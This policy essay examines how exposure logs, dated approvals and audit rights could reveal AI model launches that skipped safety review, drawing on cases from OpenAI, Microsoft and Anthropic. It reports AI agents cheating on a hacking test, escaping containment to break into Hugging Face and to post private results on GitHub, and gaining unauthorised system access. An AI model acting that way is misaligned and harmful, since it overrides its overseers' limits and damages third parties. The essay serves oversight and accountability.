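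The explanation works less well for the other categories. OpenAI gives priority to biological threats, and a biology rating covers much of the CBRN category, but it does not cover nuclear or radiological weapons. A self-improvement rating is even further from a full assessment of loss of control, because it could miss a model that is poor at AI research but good at deceiving the people who monitor it.

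The pattern of missing tiers suggests habit more than concealment. If OpenAI had wanted to hide a worrying rating for loss of control, it would have had no reason to also leave out Astra's tier for cyber offense, which it had already announced was critical. It seems more likely that OpenAI's lawyers and policy staff wrote the new framework to explain existing practice to regulators, while the people who prepare system cards kept using the old one. That would be a fairly innocent explanation for the missing cyber and CBRN tiers, but it would not show that anyone had assessed loss of control.

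### What the attorney general has done

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has acted against OpenAI over a different matter. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the company whose website had hosted WizardLM-2. By the end of September, Bonta had opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

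Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accused the company of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

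The state cites its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, in the caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. That choice makes sense because SB 53 fits the Hugging Face attack poorly. Most of its definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, and the state would have to prove each of those elements.

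SB 53 could still matter in the case because California's unfair competition law also covers unlawful business practices, so a breach of another statute can support a claim. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which resembles the Midas Project's complaint. But the opening allegations concern the testing of models inside OpenAI, so a ruling on them would not decide whether the company properly assessed GPT-5.6 or Astra before launch. Bonta is not known to have brought a case over the missing tiers or GPT-5.3-Codex.

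In the lawsuit, the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the figure is accurate, OpenAI had a good deal of evidence about loss of control, and it should have reported any incidents from before September to whoever assessed Astra.

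### Dated tier assignments

Under its framework, OpenAI writes down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, so it ought to have a document that would settle the September complaint. For each of the three launches, an investigator should ask for that justification and the tiers assigned for cyber offense, CBRN weapons and loss of control. The approval record should include each tier, its date and the evidence for it.

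If OpenAI assigned all of Astra's tiers before 3 September, the remaining question is whether it published enough. If it has only Preparedness ratings from before the launch, the investigator should look for a note from that time explaining how the ratings corresponded to the tiers, and check whether anyone had considered a model's ability to deceive its monitors. A loss-of-control rating that OpenAI first wrote down after Forlini's article of 14 September would show only what the company thought after it was accused.

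## How records can expose a launch that lacked approval

The dispute over OpenAI's missing tiers concerns three known launches, so an investigator would know which documents to request. A bypass that nobody has reported is harder to find. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India stayed out of the news for about a year and a half and became public only because insiders talked. A company with a complete exposure log and dated approvals could find such a launch by comparing the two, without waiting for a whistleblower.

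### Matching each launch to an approval

The comparison has to start from the exposure log, because the log covers what outsiders could actually use. Each entry should mark a moment when a model version became available to a new group of outside users or for a new purpose. For every entry, the investigator looks for an approval that passes five checks:

1. It names the same version of the model.
2. It covers the same use, such as a public chatbot or a service for developers.
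3. It covers the same users, by number, country or type of customer.
4. Its date and time are earlier than the first outside access.
5. The company met the conditions attached to it.

An entry with no such approval is a suspected bypass. It may have an innocent explanation, such as a mistyped version number or a written waiver of the review from someone with the power to grant it. Such a waiver can count as an approval if it passes the same five checks.

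The fifth check takes the most work. If the reviewers allowed a trial with no more than 500 users and the log shows a 501st user on 10 June, the approval stopped covering the trial that day. Other conditions need other records, such as the server settings that show whether a filter was on. A condition like "monitor complaints closely" is too vague to check. The reviewers could instead have required a named employee to read every complaint within two working days.

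The investigator also has to apply the rules in force on the day of the launch, and developers change their rules often. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists eight versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, since September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). Three of them took effect in April and May 2026. An investigator would have to judge a launch in March 2026 under version 3.0, even if version 3.3 had since replaced it.

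### An invented year of twelve launches

Imagine a developer whose models are all called Heron. Its exposure log for one year contains 12 launches, and its files contain 10 approvals.

| Launch | Version in the log | First outside access | Approval on file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Eight different versions | Various dates | Same version, earlier date, conditions met | Match |
| 9 | Heron 2.1 | 3 March | Heron 2.1, dated 12 March | Nine days late |
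| 10 | Heron 2.3 | 6 May | Heron 2.2, dated 28 April | Wrong version |
| 11 | Heron Mini | 17 June | None | No approval |
| 12 | Heron 3 preview | 2 September | None | No approval |

Four of the 12 launches fail the check. In launch 10, engineers retrained the approved version to fix a fault and released the result under a new number. They may have believed that the approval still applied. Whether it did depends on the company's rule about modified models. Launch 11 was a trial on 1% of users in one country. Launch 12 was a preview that the company offered under a code name on another firm's website.

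Suppose an auditor starts from the 10 approvals and traces each one to a launch. She finds the approval with the late date and the one for the wrong version, but she misses launches 11 and 12 because they have no approvals to trace. Her method therefore misses the most serious kind of bypass, a launch that nobody reviewed. She reports two failures in 10, or 20%, when the true figure is four in 12, or 33%. An auditor who only checked that each approval had a signature and a date would report no failures.

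Tracing approvals forward to launches is still useful as a second step. Heron 2.2 was approved but has no matching launch. The company may have dropped that version, and the missing launch is a clue that engineers released something else in its place. If the company had publicly announced an approved model that was missing from the log, the auditor would know that the log was incomplete.

Financial auditors face the same problem when they check whether someone approved each change to the software behind a company's accounts before it went live. They usually take the list of changes from the system that installed them and trace each one back to an approved request, because a list of approved requests would leave out any change that nobody requested. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, requires auditors who rely on a company's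 own information to test whether it is accurate and complete, or to test the controls meant to keep it so.

### Why a small sample misses rare bypasses

Anyone can check 12 launches by hand, but a large developer may have hundreds in a year if it counts trials and new versions separately. Auditors often test a few dozen examples of a procedure instead of all of them. If 2 out of 200 launches bypassed the review and an auditor picked 25 launches at random, the chance of missing both bypasses would be about 77%.

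The easiest way to work out her chance of success is to start with the chance that she misses both. She leaves 175 of the 200 launches unexamined, so the first bypass is among them with probability 175/200. If it is, the other 199 launches include 174 that she also leaves unexamined, so she misses the second bypass with probability 174/199. The chance that she misses both is

175/200 × 174/199 = 30,450/39,800 ≈ 0.765.

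Her chance of finding at least one is therefore 1 − 0.765, or about 23.5%.

The same sample of 25 works well when failures are common. If 20 of the 200 launches lacked approval, she would find at least one of them about 94% of the time. The sample can therefore show whether a company usually follows its procedure, but it is a poor way to find one or two unapproved launches. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of two unapproved launches, she would have to examine 155 of the 200.

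An auditor might as well check every launch, because software can compare versions and dates for 200 of them in seconds. People can then examine the conditions of approval and the entries that failed the comparison. If the records are so poor that only a person can read them, the auditor should start with small trials, previews and retrained versions rather than choose launches at random, because these are more likely to have escaped review than a flagship model with a launch event.

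Sampling is more useful for judging the quality of reviews that did take place. Reading 25 approvals closely, along with the test results behind them, could show that reviewers often sign without enough evidence. Software that matches versions and dates would not detect this.

### Records that are hard to change

This works only if the records are reliable. The servers that answer users' requests can produce the exposure log automatically. Staff should not write it by hand, because someone who forgets to get an approval will probably forget the log entry too. For a model with open weights, such as WizardLM-2, a record of the upload takes the place of this log.

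Each log entry should include a fingerprint of the model's weights, which the server calculates from the files it has loaded. A name typed by an engineer is less reliable because it can stay the same when the model changes. The entry should also include a fingerprint of the settings, because engineers can change a chatbot's instructions, filters or tools without changing the weights. Engineers may change the instructions several times a week, so the approval has to state which changes they can make without asking again.

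Dates need protection too, because a late approval is easy to backdate. One method is to include in each entry a fingerprint of the entry before it, so that entry 101 contains a fingerprint of entry 100. If someone later alters the date in entry 100, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in entry 101. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite every later entry.

An insider who controls the whole chain could rewrite it. The company can guard against this by sending the latest fingerprint, a short string of characters, to an outside party every day. The string reveals nothing about the models, but a rewritten chain would end in a different string from the one the outsider holds. If the company records approvals in the same chain as launches, the position of a backdated approval will show that it was added late.

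The company should also divide the work. The people who approve a launch should not be able to open access to the model, the engineers who open access should not be able to create an approval, and neither group should be able to edit the log. This is ordinary practice in software security. SP 800-53, a widely used catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, has separate entries for approving changes, limiting who can make them and separating duties.

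In October 2024, Anthropic described plans, which it called non-binding, for several controls of this kind, mainly to protect its models from theft and misuse. Staff computers would run only approved software, and software packages would carry data about their origin. More than one person would have to authorise access to a model's weights, and the security team would review changes to infrastructure. Similar technology could also extend the upload check suggested for WizardLM-2 to hosted models, by restricting public servers to models with approved fingerprints.

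Engineers may reasonably object that they cannot wait for a committee in an emergency, such as when a model starts giving out dangerous instructions at night. Closing access or going back to an earlier approved version should need no new approval. For other urgent repairs, the company could let two authorised people make a change together, provided that the system logs it and reviewers examine it the next day. An auditor should question the company about its use of these exceptions if it has an emergency every week.

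When two companies share a review, they should also share part of the log. Microsoft's servers could have automatically notified the Deployment Safety Board whenever a new OpenAI model began answering outside users, giving the time, the country, the model's fingerprint and the approximate number of users. The board would then have learned about a test in India on the day it began. The notices need not include any conversations. If a company worried about revealing an unannounced product to a partner that is also a competitor, the notices could go to a small group bound to secrecy.

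### False entries

A chain of fingerprints can reveal that an entry was changed later, but not whether it was true when it was written. An engineer could also run a model on a server outside the normal system, which would produce no entry. The auditor therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the log.

She could open an ordinary customer account, use the product for a few minutes and later check that the log lists her conversations under the right version. She could also compare the log with bills for computing power, since a large group of chips with no users in the log needs an explanation. User complaints are another useful check on the log. Deepa Gupta's post about Sydney was on a public forum, where nobody on the Bing team could have changed its date to match the log.

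A genuine approval means little if it was based on a softened assessment, but it can still pass all five checks. If Google's leaders approved Bard on that basis, for example, the version, the users and the date would still be right. Matching also doesn't show whether a company's directors knew about a launch, which has to be checked in the notice record.

### Trials, previews and internal use

An accurate log can also leave out launches because of how the company defines "launch". Two state laws similar to California's define deployment in much the same way. New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) makes the same exception for development and evaluation, and Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) adds research.

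Outside testers need a model before anyone can decide whether it is safe to release, but leaving their access out of the log could also hide a trial on the public from auditors. It is better to log all outside access and let staff mark an entry as exempt, with a reason that an auditor can dispute.

Internal use is a bigger gap, because there is no outside user to log when only employees and the company's own systems use a model. Yet in 2026, two unreleased OpenAI models affected the outside world. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes both cases. The models involved in the Hugging Face attack included a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual guardrails and a more capable unreleased model. They were trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability and broke into a database that contained the answers. In the other case, an unreleased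 model had instructions to keep its test results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public website for software.

Nobody had given outsiders access to these models, so even a complete exposure log would have had no entry for either incident. A developer would need a second log, of internal use, that recorded which models its staff and systems could run, with which tools and safeguards, and whether those models had any connection to the internet. An investigator could match that log to internal approvals in the same way. This would show whether anyone had accepted the risk of running a model without guardrails, though it would not have stopped the model from escaping.

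All three state laws require developers to describe how they review risks before using a model extensively inside the company, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments. California's summaries go to its emergency services office, where a single adviser reviews them, according to Transformer.

Requiring a full launch review for every internal experiment would be excessive, because developers find many faults by letting staff use unfinished models. OpenAI withdrew the model in the GitHub incident and restored it only after improving its safeguards, although no law required this. It also seems to have waited at least ten weeks before telling the public. A reasonable compromise would be to require approval when a model gets new powers inside the company, such as access to the internet or to the code that trains its successors, and to exempt ordinary testing.

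### Who may inspect the records

Outside inspectors have very different rights under the European rules, the two state laws and Anthropic's own policy.

| Rules | Start | Who may look behind the published reports | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Enforcement from 2 August 2026 | The European Commission and experts it appoints | The Commission has to ask |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Nobody has an express right | The state receives reports and summaries |
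| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 1 January 2028 | An auditor whom the developer hires | The state receives a redacted report |
| Anthropic's policy | April 2026 | Outside reviewers of its risk reports | Anthropic can change the policy |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can choose whether to follow the code, but have to comply with the AI Act either way. Companies that sign the code must send a safety report to the Commission's AI Office before a model goes on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* called these reports "basically system cards", so they may not show who approved the launch. They are still valuable evidence, because the AI Office holds a copy that the company cannot quietly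 revise after something goes wrong.

The Commission can also demand information to check whether a developer is complying with the Act. Its request must state the purpose, the information required and a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. Such a request is the Commission's most likely way to obtain an approval record or an exposure log. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*.

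For such an evaluation, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) lets the Commission ask for the weights, the source code, the servers that host the model and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Experts with that access could check which version was running on a particular day. The Commission may also order a developer to switch off any logging that would track the evaluation. This protects the experts' work, but it could leave a gap in the log, and a later auditor would need a note from the Commission to explain the gap.

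The regulation also lets the Commission act before it finishes an investigation. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and early evidence that a developer has broken the Act, the Commission can order the developer not to put a model on the market. An approval record that the developer could produce the same day would be very useful to both.

New York's law is much weaker on inspection. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive reports of serious incidents and summaries of internal risk assessments. The law requires no audit, and it does not expressly let the office inspect a developer's files. Like California's law, it makes a developer keep the full text of any document it redacts for publication, but that duty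 does not cover approvals the developer never published.

Under a stricter earlier text from the New York State Senate, a developer would have had to keep its complete safety protocol, with the date of every revision, while the model was in use and for five years afterwards. An investigator could then have worked out which rules applied on any launch date. Negotiators later replaced much of the bill with wording close to California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

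The new office can still make rules that require extra reports, so it might ask developers to report when each model was approved and when people outside the company first got access. The attorney general can also sue a large developer for breaking its own framework and could seek the records during the lawsuit, but by then somebody must already suspect that the developer bypassed the review.

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an independent audit every year, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The auditor checks whether a large developer is complying with the law, which requires it to follow its own safety framework. The auditor has a right to all reasonably necessary materials, which should include launch logs and approvals if the framework commits the developer to a review before launch. The developer chooses and pays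 the auditor, but it can't make the payment depend on the result, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.

The developer can make her work inconvenient by requiring her to read the records on its premises and barring her from taking notes or copying anything. She could still match 200 launches if the developer let her run the comparison on one of its computers, but this would be difficult with paper files and no notes.

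The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied". Two bypasses in 200 launches might not change that conclusion, although she would have to describe them if they were material deviations. She must also assess the company's internal controls and explain her method and the kind of information she reviewed. Readers could therefore learn whether she started from the launches or the approvals, and whether she checked all of them or a sample, unless the company redacted that part.

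The state gets less information than the auditor. The developer sends a redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, and DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. The legislators seem to have expected that the state might get one anyway, because the law exempts any unredacted reports it holds from freedom of information requests. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. If it fails to arrange an audit, it can face a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation.

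As in California, a developer can comply by promising little. If its framework doesn't include a review before small trials, the developer could pass the audit with dozens of unreviewed trials in its log. Even so, an annual audit would catch lapses that now come to light only when an employee speaks out.

### Anthropic's report on itself

Until audits begin, finding lapses depends largely on whether companies report their own. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (October 2024) described the company's first review of how well it had followed its framework. Anthropic had completed a set of evaluations three days late, when its rules required one every three months.

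Anthropic listed other shortfalls on its policy updates page. Some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one area, the tests were not designed to show the safety margin the policy called for. The company had also changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, though it considered the rule on such changes ambiguous. It judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk and said it had used the extra three days to improve the evaluations.

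The late evaluations were periodic checks, and Anthropic did not describe them as a condition of any particular launch, so the delay did not bypass a launch approval. The case is still a useful example of self-reporting, because an outsider would have been unlikely to notice a three-day delay. Anthropic also rightly concluded that it needed a better way to track its own compliance. But its account omits the evaluation dates and the model's name, so readers cannot check the length of the delay or the claim that the risk was minimal. The disclosure also doesn't show whether a company would admit a serious lapse, because admitting a small one carries little risk.

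Anthropic responded by extending the interval from three months to six, so the same delay would no longer break the rule. It said the shorter interval had pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness. The complaints about GPT-4o's single week of tests suggest that this concern is fair. The post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* called the new wording weaker and argued that a firm commitment to a full assessment at least every six months would have been better. An investigator would want both versions of the rule, because a company that changes its rules after a lapse can later appear never to have broken them.

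Anthropic has since made it easier for employees to report possible breaches of the policy by adding more complaint channels and a way to ask informal questions. In April 2026, it also gave more power to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors. The trust can now request an external review of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the choice of reviewers. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, Anthropic said it was planning to work with METR on an independent review.

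These promises concern risk reports and particular incidents, so they do not clearly give a reviewer the right to see every launch and approval. The trust could also ask for that access so that a reviewer could compare a year of Anthropic's launches with its approvals. But under the policy as Anthropic describes it, the company would still have to agree to share its logs.
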